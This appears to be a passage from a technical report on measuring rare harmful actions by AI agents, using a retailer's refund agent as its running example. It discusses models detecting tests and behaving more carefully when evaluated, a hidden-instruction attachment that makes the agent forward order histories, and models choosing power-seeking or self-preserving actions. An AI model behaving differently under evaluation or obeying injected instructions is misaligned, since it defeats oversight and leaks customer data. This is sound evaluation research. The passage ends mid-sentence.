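Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because a test agent with access to live systems could pay real refunds, but one without working tools would behave unrealistically. OpenAI addressed this by having another language model write the tools' responses. It tested the approach on about 120,000 coding tasks from its own staff.

The simulator was unconvincing at first. When a model compared a simulated run with the real one, it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator four aids:

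- the original run, so that identical tool calls could receive identical results;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time;
- a database of past tool calls and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

With these aids, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The retailer could build a similar test by restoring the order database to its state on the day of each old case and connecting the agent to a dummy payment service.

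Outside auditors usually have no access to a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues instead replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to its release. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. Using WildChat, they also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. An auditor could use public conversations for a rough check on a chatbot, but the study did not test whether they work for agents. An auditor of the refund agent would do better to ask the retailer for a random sample of past cases, with personal data removed.

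### Models that recognise tests

A realistic test can mislead if the model detects the test and behaves more carefully. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations and task records as real use or evaluations. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. Most of the cues were obvious, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py.

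Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In tests designed to provoke scheming, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. These figures exclude any awareness that the model did not write down.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with the newer GPT-6 Astra and found signs of test awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had produced. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so the test awareness that the models expressed does not explain the difference.

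Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found in its own tests that Astra was aware of being evaluated in 41.1% to 50.6% of runs, depending on how much reasoning the model could do. Because of that rate and the short time it had for testing, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

For the refund agent, the tester can remove obvious signs of a test, such as customers called "Test User" or orders that all date from the same minute. The tester can then compare violation rates in tests and live cases to see whether the agent behaves differently. However, no number of trials can bound the violation rate of an agent that behaves differently after approval.

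### Judges that miss violations

A trial counts as clean when the scoring finds no violation, even if one occurred. Suppose the judge catches 80% of violations and never flags a compliant run. If an agent's violation rate is p, the judge flags 0.8p of its runs. After 1,000 trials without a flag, the flag rate could be up to 0.3% at 95% confidence, so the violation rate could be up to 0.3% / 0.8, or 0.375%. To rule out a violation rate of 1% at the same confidence, the retailer would need 373 clean trials instead of the 299 needed with a perfect judge.

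The 80% catch rate is itself an estimate, usually from runs that people have already labelled. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) includes this uncertainty in its results, and does not treat a judge as perfect just because it missed nothing in a calibration sample. Suppose the retailer gives the judge 50 runs with known violations and it catches 40. If the tester divides the 5% risk of error equally between the judge's catch rate and the agent's violation rate, each is estimated at 97.5% confidence. The judge's true catch rate could then be as low as 66%, and 1,000 trials without a flag support an upper bound of 0.56% on the agent's violation rate. If the judge catches all 50, the bound is still 0.40%.

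*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one set of 100 test conversations, the automatic check flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A zero from such a check gives no useful upper limit on the defect rate, because a check that never flags anything gives the same result for good and bad agents.

The judge had often noticed the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes described faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation. But its form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a hard-coded condition, regardless of the judge's scores.

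The retailer should therefore put known violations through the whole scoring process, from the log to the final verdict. The planted violations need to resemble real ones, or the judge's catch rate on them will be a poor guide to its performance in the test. Human reviewers miss things too. When two people independently labelled 80 of the coffee agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on 8.

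### Judges that raise false alarms

When violations are rare, most of a judge's flags can be false even if it rarely flags compliant runs. Suppose violations occur once in 10,000 runs and the judge wrongly flags 1% of compliant runs. In a million runs, there would be about 100 violations and 10,000 false flags. Even if the judge catches every violation, about 99% of its flags would be false.

The same judge would make the zero-violation test useless. An agent that never breaks the rule would have only a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a flag. The retailer can solve this by having people review each flagged run before it counts as a violation. In live use, that would mean about 27 reviews a day, which is manageable.

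Reviewers cannot find the violations the judge missed by reading only the cases it flagged. If it catches 80 of the 100 violations, the other 20 are among roughly 990,000 unflagged cases, and a reviewer would have to read about 50,000 of those, on average, to find one. Reviewers can estimate the catch rate with much less work by planting violations and counting how many the judge flags.

When people cannot review every flag, a formula can correct the measured rate. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening:

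violation rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of violations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of compliant runs that it doesn't flag. If the judge flags 1.5% of runs, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, the estimated violation rate after correcting for its errors is 0.63%. If the specificity is 98.5% instead, the estimate falls to zero. When violations are rare and most flags are false, a small error in the assumed specificity can therefore change the corrected estimate greatly.

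A correction for one model may also be wrong for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured judges by the denominator of this formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.18 on answers from one model and 0.53 on answers from another. Applying one correction to both models there made the more accurate model look worse. If the retailer changes the agent's model, it should recalibrate the judge on runs from the new one.

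Judges can also sit inside wrappers, where a false alarm blocks a real action.

### Checking the final state or every action

The retailer can avoid many of these errors by replacing the judge with code wherever the rule allows it. Many tests of agents, including Li and colleagues' business tasks, compare the final databases with the correct result. This comparison can miss violations during the task.

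| Rule | Check of the final state | Check of every action |
|---|---|---|
| A: daily refund cap | Finds a total above the cap, but may miss an excess refund that the agent later reversed | Finds every payment, including reversed ones |
| B: personal data | Misses an email that left no trace in the databases | Finds every recipient and what each email contained |
| C: notice of rights | Finds a missing notice, but may not show whether it came before the case closed | Compares the times of the notice and the closure |

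Checking every action requires a complete, timestamped log. Code can then resolve most questions under the three rules, so a judge is needed only for questions of meaning, such as whether an email contains personal data.

Judges do this best when the evidence is in one message. Zhang and colleagues found that the judge sometimes caught an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language in the coffee agent's conversations. It almost never caught faults that required comparing distant parts of a conversation, such as an order confirmation that referred to a proposal several messages earlier. They suggest showing the judge how the cart and other records changed at each step, but have not tested this. For Rule C, the retailer could use code to find the notice and confirm that it came before the closure, and use the judge only to assess the notice's wording.

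## Estimating the probability of rare harmful actions

A test with no violations can show that the violation rate is below a limit, but estimating the rate requires observing some violations. If an agent breaks a rule at rate p, an estimate from n runs has a relative standard error of about 1/√(np). A relative standard error of 20% therefore requires 25 expected violations, or 250,000 runs if the rate is 1 in 10,000. Even with exactly 25 violations in those runs, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.65 to 1.48 per 10,000. At one in a million, the highest rate the retailer could tolerate for Rule B, the same precision requires 25 million runs.

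When violations are rare, nearly all sampled runs comply with the rule and add little information. Several methods, mostly borrowed from physics and engineering, make violations more common in the sample and then correct the estimate to account for this.

### Repeated sampling of the same request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much testers miss when they take one response per prompt. They gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, to five models trained to refuse such requests. The requests were plainly worded, with no attempt to bypass the models' safeguards. Each model answered each request once at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) and then 10,000 times at temperature 1. A judge model scored the responses. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response.

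| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two models that tied on the greedy test ended ten points apart. Some of the rise could come from the judge's mistakes, since a judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless responses would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made mistakes less often than that, at least on Olmo's responses.

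### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues took more than 3 million responses from each model to produce that table. Importance sampling needs fewer because it draws from a second model that misbehaves more often. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model produces output x, and let h(x) be 1 if x breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The second model produces x with probability Q(x). Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves the violation rate unchanged:

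p = Σₓ P(x) h(x) = Σₓ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the second model's outputs, in which each violation counts for P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. This ratio is its weight, w(x). The tester draws n outputs from the second model and calculates

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ)

The estimate is right on average as long as the second model can produce every violation that the original can. The toy support agent described earlier denies a request in 1.9% of runs at temperature 1 and in 7.9% at temperature 2. A tester could sample it at temperature 2 and count each denial as 0.019/0.079, or about 0.24, of a denial.

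In an ideal case, every violation has the same weight. If the original model breaks the rule once in 10,000 runs and the second model does so in 5% of runs, that weight must be 0.0001/0.05, or 0.002. In 500 samples from the second model, the tester expects 25 violations, which give an estimate of 25 × 0.002 / 500, or 0.0001, for the original model. The standard error is about 20%, the same as with 250,000 plain runs, so this method needs 500 times fewer runs.

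### Uneven weights

Real weights vary, and this can use up most of the saving. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts. In relative terms,

variance / p² = (1/n) × [ (1 − r)/r + v/r ]

where r is the share of the second model's samples that are violations, and v is the variance of the weights among those violations, divided by the square of their mean. The first part shrinks as violations become more common. The second is zero only if all the weights are equal.

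Suppose the refund agent breaks Rule B in two ways, by copying an outsider into an email and by forwarding an attachment, and each accounts for about half of its violations. The second model also breaks the rule in 5% of runs, but 99% of its violations involve copying an outsider, with a weight of 0.001, and only 1% involve forwarding an attachment, with a weight of 0.101. The average weight is still 0.002, but v is now about 25. The tester needs roughly 13,000 samples for a 20% error, so the reduction in samples drops from 500-fold to about 20-fold.

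A tester who stopped at 500 samples might never notice the problem, because there is a 78% chance that none of them would contain a forwarded attachment. In that case, the estimate would be about half the true rate, and the weights would look perfectly even. Yang and colleagues likewise say of their own method that the observed weights cannot prove that the second model covers unseen violations.

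### Savings in practice

Angell and colleagues sampled from a version of the target model that they had altered to give harmful answers more often, but kept close enough to the original for the importance weights to stay manageable. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report that 500 samples can be enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. They also measured flattery and invented facts on small sets of harmless prompts, where the method's advantage over plain sampling grew as the behaviour became rarer.

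The estimates' agreement with plain sampling is better established for moderately rare harmful responses than for very rare ones. The benchmark was 10,000 plain samples, in which an event of probability 1 in 10,000 occurs only once on average, and the comparison left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful response. Even for a probability of 1 in 1,000 (0.1%), 10,000 samples leave a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%.

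Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, got much poorer results from the same method. With 1,024 samples per estimate on Llama-3.1-8B, its average error was 31% for disinformation, 44% for harassment and 129% for illegal goods. But for disinformation and harassment, the second model, an altered version of the original, gave harmful responses less often than the original did, although its purpose is to give them more often. The result is therefore better evidence of how much the method depends on the choice of second model than of how well it works with a good one.

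Yang and colleagues train a copy of the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. For the rarest group, which concerned whether particular tokens appeared in a text, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training. The estimates were still rough. For events on GPT-2 rarer than one in 10 million, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That may be accurate enough to distinguish a rate of one in a billion from one in a million, but not to tell whether an agent's rate is just above or just below a limit.

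### The cross-entropy method

Instead of altering the model, a tester can search for inputs that cause failures. Kim and colleagues did this with school arithmetic problems that had blanks for names and numbers, with about 100,000 versions of each of nine templates. They used the cross-entropy method, which learns from each batch of failures where to look next:

1. Start with every value of every blank equally likely.
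2. Run the model on a batch of problems and keep those it gets wrong.
3. Weight each failure by the problem's ordinary probability divided by its current one.
4. Move the probability of each value a tenth of the way towards its weighted share of the failures.
5. After ten rounds, mix some of the original distribution back in and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

The mixing limits the damage from uneven weights. If the original distribution makes up 10% of the final mixture, no weight can exceed 10.

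The method works well when failures cluster, and in this study they often did. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 86% of the failures on one template came from problems with 1 cup of water. The model tended to convert the cup into teaspoons, which the problem didn't ask for. The fraction 2/7 appeared in 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on another template, and an area of 35 appeared in 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures on a third.

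Gemini's template also produced the largest saving, 156-fold. The model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong, so a search could concentrate on very few problems. Savings on the other templates never exceeded about 17-fold. Many were below threefold, and a few settings had none.

Most savings were modest, partly because some violations occur outside the cases that receive extra testing. Suppose 80% of the refund agent's violations occur in cases with an attachment. Testing more of those cases can cut the number of runs by at most about fivefold, because the tester still has to find the other 20% among cases without one. A larger saving would require those remaining violations to cluster too.

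Kim and colleagues also counted a failure only when the majority of several answers to the same problem was wrong. Voting removes occasional slips but leaves the errors that a model makes consistently. The 156-fold saving came with 16 answers per problem, and the same template gave at most a 1.3-fold saving with four. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work less well without voting. The refund agent acts once per case, without a vote, so an occasional slip can send an email to the wrong person.

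The search also needs some failures to learn from. If a batch contains none, the search makes no progress. Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Splitting avoids this problem by approaching the event in stages. If the agent can reach event F only by passing through F₁ and then F₂, the probability is a product of larger ones:

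P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F | F₂)

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to two costly behaviours, extremely long responses and endless repetition. Their method, RareTrap, turns a list of random numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens, so that a small change in the numbers gives a related prompt. It runs 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 with the longest responses, and randomly changes those until it has 1,000 again, rejecting any change that makes the response shorter than the shortest of the 100. Each round therefore narrows the search to a set of prompts about a tenth as probable as the last.

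For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cutoffs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the final set, 33.5% of responses reached the target of 20,000 tokens, which gives an estimate of 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 runs. Plain sampling would have produced about one such response in the same number of runs. In four other configurations, the average of five RareTrap estimates fell within the interval from plain sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that those comparisons cover.

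Rule B gives the search no natural measure of progress comparable to response length, because an email either discloses personal data or does not. The retailer would have to define the stages itself. Suppose the agent drafts an email containing personal data in 10% of runs, adds an unapproved address to 1% of those drafts, and sends 10% of the resulting emails without correcting the mistake. The violation rate is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. The tester could run 250 cases to collect about 25 drafts, continue from saved copies of those drafts 2,500 times to get about 25 with an unapproved address, and continue from those another 250 times. The total is 3,000 full or partial runs.

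If the stages were independent, the combined error would be about 33%, which plain sampling would need roughly 90,000 runs to match. The real error would be larger, because many continuations share the same few drafts. The stages also have to cover every route to the violation. If the agent can disclose data through a delivery service's web form, a chain of stages built around emails will miss those disclosures.

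Splitting can also work within a single response. Liu and colleagues start many partial responses from the unaltered model, each with an equal weight. At intervals, their program groups similar responses, copies those in sparse groups and drops some from crowded groups, then divides each group's total weight equally among its members. The estimate is the total weight of the responses that end up harmful. It is right on average however the program forms the groups, but it is hard to find groupings that reduce the number of samples needed. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 80,000 in a small story-writing model, the best grouping roughly halved that number. Grouping by a toxicity score alone made the method less efficient than plain sampling.

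With this approach, the samples remain usable if the definition of a violation changes, for instance because a court widens the meaning of personal data. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event almost seven times as common. With the old samples, Angell and colleagues' method underestimated the new probability by 58%, while estimates from the better groupings were off by about 2%.

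*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a random walk through complete responses, favouring those that score highly on the behaviour of interest. In tests by Yang and colleagues, this approach produced no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### Scoring the estimates

To compare such methods, researchers need problems with known answers and a way to score errors. Squared error is unsuitable because it treats estimates of one in a million and one in a billion as almost equally good when the truth is one in 10 million. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up the benchmark that later work has built on. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and input type to measure how often tiny language models chose a particular next token. The methods had to estimate probabilities between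 one in a billion and one in 100,000 with only 65,536 runs.

If the true probability is p and the estimate is e, Wu and Hilton's score, the Itakura–Saito loss, is

loss = p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

The loss depends only on the ratio between the true probability and the estimate, so a tenfold error in a given direction scores the same however rare the event is. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero scores infinity, which is a problem because methods that search for failures often find none. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester in practice would not have. After this adjustment, importance sampling scored better than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity.

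Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the score with one that needs no such adjustment:

loss = ∫ₚᵉ (t − p) (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At an α of 1.5, the loss is about the same whether the estimate is too low or too high by a given factor. At 2, the loss is larger for underestimates, and if ε is also zero, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss.

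The best method depended on α. With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, Parulekar and Liu's own splitting method, which works on the model's internal activity, performed best on two of the three small models and roughly tied on the third. With heavier penalties for underestimates, it did worse than one of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods, which tends to overestimate. A retailer worried about false passes might prefer the extrapolation method, but its estimates are not upper bounds and can still be too low in a particular case.

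The retailer can't check an estimate of how often its own agent commits the rarest violations, because it doesn't know the true rate. It can first try the method on a more common violation, one it can measure by plain sampling, and compare the estimate with the measured rate. Even in the benchmark, the rarest reference values are uncertain, because a value of one in a billion is based on about four observations.

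### What each probability refers to

These methods answer different questions, which makes their figures easy to misuse.

| Method | Access needed | What varies | What the probability describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Model weights | Outputs | Responses to one prompt |
| Yang and colleagues | Model weights and the means to train a copy | Outputs | Responses to one prompt |
| Liu and colleagues | The model's internal activity | Outputs | Responses to one prompt |
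| Kim and colleagues | Prompts and answers | Inputs | Majority answers to versions of a template |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts and responses | Mainly inputs | Responses to artificial prompts |
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | The model's weights or internal activity | Inputs | Next tokens after random text |

A retailer that rents its model through an interface can use only the methods that work from prompts and responses.

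The methods that vary outputs estimate qₛ, the violation rate in one scenario, but the retailer needs the average over its real mix of cases. The rate can differ greatly even between similar scenarios. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. Rewording one request to Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The retailer would therefore have to estimate qₛ for many randomly chosen cases and average the results. Predicting the worst result among far more cases than it has tested would also require extrapolation.

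The methods that vary inputs depend just as much on where the inputs come from. When Eshra and colleagues built their prompts from a different model's vocabulary, some estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. They describe their figures as "not estimates of deployment prevalence", so the 1 in 3,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 does not mean one customer in 3,000 would receive a 20,000-token reply. Deployment Simulation, by contrast, starts from real conversations but cannot measure rates below about 1 in 200,000.

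### From single responses to long agent runs

Searches in December 2026 found no published test of these estimators on tool-using agents. Yang and colleagues cite agents that delete databases or leak data as motivation, but their experiments concern short texts. Angell and colleagues leave reasoning models, multi-turn conversations and agents to future work. The results on arithmetic and single responses show that the methods can work, but not how much they would save someone testing agents.

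Importance sampling has a particular difficulty with long runs. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its steps:

w = w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ

Suppose each step multiplies the weight by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The average weight stays at 1, but the number of samples needed grows by a factor of about 1.25ⁿ over n steps. A 10-step run needs about 9 times as many samples, and a 28-step run needs about 500 times as many, enough to cancel the whole saving in the ideal case above. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports averages of 28 steps for agents fixing software and 33 for agents working at a command line, with some runs reaching 200.

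A tester could limit the growth by using the altered model only at the steps that matter, such as choosing an email's recipient, and the original everywhere else. The unaltered steps then have a weight of exactly 1. Angell and colleagues show that responses from simulated users and tools also cancel out of the weight if they follow the same rules with both models. The estimate then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

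Searching over inputs looks easier to transfer, because a refund case has details the tester can vary, such as the customer's language, the amount, the attachments and the person the customer wants copied in. The tester can use each value's frequency in real cases as the ordinary distribution, so that the result describes the retailer's own cases. How much testing this saves would depend on how tightly the agent's violations cluster, which nobody knows before testing. Splitting would need saved copies of the databases and the conversation at each stage, as in the tests of stricter blocks that restarted agents partway through a run.

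Even with a 20-fold reduction in runs, the top of Angell and colleagues' range, estimating a rate of one in a million would take 1.25 million runs, more than the retailer handles in a year. The retailer can still add each violation it finds to its permanent tests and block the action that caused it, even if the estimate is poor.

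## Forecasting failures at deployment scale

A violation rate too small to show up in a test can still produce many violations in a year. If an agent breaks a rule with probability p in each of n cases, the expected number of violations is np. If the cases are also independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is close to 1 − e^(−np) when p is small. For a million cases a year, this gives:

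| Violation rate | Expected violations a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the chance of any disclosure under Rule B below 5% a year, the retailer needs a rate below about 1 in 19.5 million. Confirming that with the zero-violation rule would take 58 million clean trials.

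Dependence between cases doesn't change the expected number of violations, but it does change the chance of having at least one. Suppose violations come in batches of 50, because a faulty update affects many customers before anyone notices. An average of one violation a year then means one batch every 50 years on average. The chance of any violation in a given year is about 2%, compared with 63% if cases were independent, but a year with a batch has 50 violations.

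### Weighting violations by severity

Two agents can have the same violation rate and very different expected losses. If violations of type k occur with probability pₖ and each costs Lₖ, the expected yearly loss is

n × Σ pₖLₖ

Two agents might each break Rule B in 1 case in 100,000, or ten times a year. Each time the first agent does so, it sends one order confirmation to a customer's old address, which costs £200 to put right. The second makes the same mistake in nine breaches out of ten, but in the other it emails out a file of customer records, which costs £2 million. The expected losses are £2,000 a year for the first agent and about £2,002,000 for the second.

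A test that only counts violations would not distinguish these agents. Each would commit about one violation in 100,000 trials, and the worse agent's violation would probably be a £200 mistake. It would take a million trials, on average, to see one leaked file. Even in live use, the worse agent has a 37% chance of leaking no files in a year.

Eshra and colleagues argue that safety measures should relate the severity of a behaviour to its probability. For Rule B, the retailer could estimate how often the loss exceeds £100, £10,000 and £1 million, and set a separate limit for each.

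### How the largest values in a sample grow

The retailer's worst cases in a year will probably be worse than any in a test of 1,000 cases. One way to forecast them is extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a few decades of river levels.

If the share of a quantity's values above s is e^(−s), then 1 value in n exceeds ln n. This level is 4.6 for 1 in 100, 6.9 for 1 in 1,000 and 9.2 for 1 in 10,000, rising by 2.3 with each tenfold increase in n. Someone who had measured only the first two levels could predict the third by adding another 2.3, without collecting 10,000 values.

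The largest values of many quantities come close to following this formula, though most quantities do not follow it exactly. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample, suitably rescaled, follows one of three types of distribution. The Gumbel type arises when the tail thins out roughly exponentially, as in this example. The Fréchet type has a heavier tail, so the steps keep getting larger, and the Weibull type has an upper limit. A forecaster has to judge which type applies and whether the sample reaches far enough into the tail for the pattern to hold.

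### Forecasting the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this theory to language models. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model shows a given behaviour in response to it. This corresponds to qₛ, the violation rate in one scenario. A query can have a measurable elicitation probability even if the model has never yet misbehaved on it, so a test without failures can still support a forecast. The method has four steps:

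1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in the test set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score higher than ψ.
4. Set S to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert it back to a probability. The result is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

On this scale, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same fraction. If the riskiest 1% of refund cases have a violation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 1 in 10,000, that fraction is 2/3. The line then gives a violation probability of 0.2% for the riskiest case in 10,000, 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000, and 6.5% for the riskiest in a million.

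Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel type partly by analogy with training, where a model's error falls in a regular way as computing power grows. The main evidence for the method is therefore how well it forecasts. To test this, they had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each question, they calculated the probability that a target model would reply with one particular harmful sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the method, which uses only the top ten scores, with a curve fitted to all of them. The table gives the average errors as factors.

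| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among the new questions | 50 | 250 |
| Share of questions above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 20 | 330 |

The forecasts in the second row used the probability of a keyword instead of that of the whole sentence, and those in the last row extended to 500,000 questions. The method never extrapolated by more than about a factor of 1,000.

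Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. That rose to 86% when Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast 90,000. The average error for the first set was 50-fold, so the other 28% of those forecasts missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the curve through all the scores.

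Two further experiments came closer to ordinary use. In one, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 questions and checked whether a harmful keyword appeared anywhere in them. Their forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any question would have more than a 50% chance of producing one. In the other, a model chose between a safe action and a power-seeking or self-preserving one under each of 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a sales or medical assistant. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no test prompt had yet made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

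A tenfold error could mean ten disclosures a year instead of one. The retailer could use a forecast with this much error to decide that an agent needs more work, but not to show that the agent meets a limit.

### Forecasts from measured harm

The fixed sentences were a shortcut, because sampling enough replies to measure each query's risk directly was too expensive. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates instead, which cover any reply that a judge considers harmful. They treated a random 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests as the test set and forecast the risk in the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

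1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The forecasts closely matched the results on the held-out queries.

This task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. Angell and colleagues did not fit a line to the tail, so their formula gives a probability of zero for any risk above the highest in the test set. The new set was also little more than twice the size of the test set. With 25 rewordings of each request split at random, almost every request would have appeared in both sets. The experiment therefore shows that the forecasts work for new wordings of familiar requests, but not that they work for new requests.

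For the refund agent, either method would require running each test case many times. Running 1,000 cases 100 times each would take 100,000 runs, and most cases would probably produce no violations and therefore no usable score. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by dropping queries that are clearly not among the riskiest.

### When the pattern breaks

A line fitted to the riskiest test cases describes only the kinds of cases in the test. Suppose 1 customer in 50,000 attaches a file with hidden instructions that make the agent forward an order history 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 cases has a 98% chance of including no such file, and the problem would not show up in the scores of the other cases. With a million customers a year, about 20 of these files would arrive and cause about 18 disclosures.

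A change in the mix of users can have a similar effect. For example, the riskiest cases might all involve gifts, where the buyer and the recipient are different people. If gifts rise from 1% of orders to 5% before Christmas, extreme cases become five times as common. In the earlier example, the forecast for the riskiest case in a million would rise from 6.5% to about 13%. Jones and colleagues assumed that the test and live queries came from the same source and did not study such shifts.

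Failures are even harder to forecast when people search for them. The simulated attackers in the experiments did not adapt to the model's replies. A real attacker who found a message that worked 6.5% of the time could send it 50 times and have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. A forecast based on ordinary customers, who would each send the message once if at all, is no use for predicting that attacker's success.

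The retailer could search for such messages, but Jones and colleagues warn that searches can find failures too rare to matter and miss others by looking in the wrong place. They also propose refitting the forecast as live queries arrive. This would help with a gradual change in customers, but perhaps not with an attacker who needs only an afternoon to succeed.

### The limit on testing for very high reliability

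Engineers faced a similar problem decades ago with aircraft software, some of which must fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once every 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years.

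Reliability growth models extrapolate a program's failure rate from how the rate fell as programmers removed earlier bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six versions. The model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and that the last bug alone would take 340,000 years to appear. This prediction assumes that the trend continues perfectly.

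They allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly, and the refund agent fits this exception quite well. At two minutes a run, 1,000 copies of the agent would need just over four days to complete the 3 million trials required for a limit of one in a million on the failure rate.

### Even odds of another failure-free period

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free test implies about the future. Let λ be the unknown failure rate, and suppose that before the test every value of λ is equally plausible. The chance of no failures during a test of length t₀ is e^(−λt₀). By Bayes' theorem, the probability density of λ after a clean test is proportional to this, and scaling it so that the total is 1 gives t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of running for a further time t without failure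 is the average of e^(−λt) over that density:

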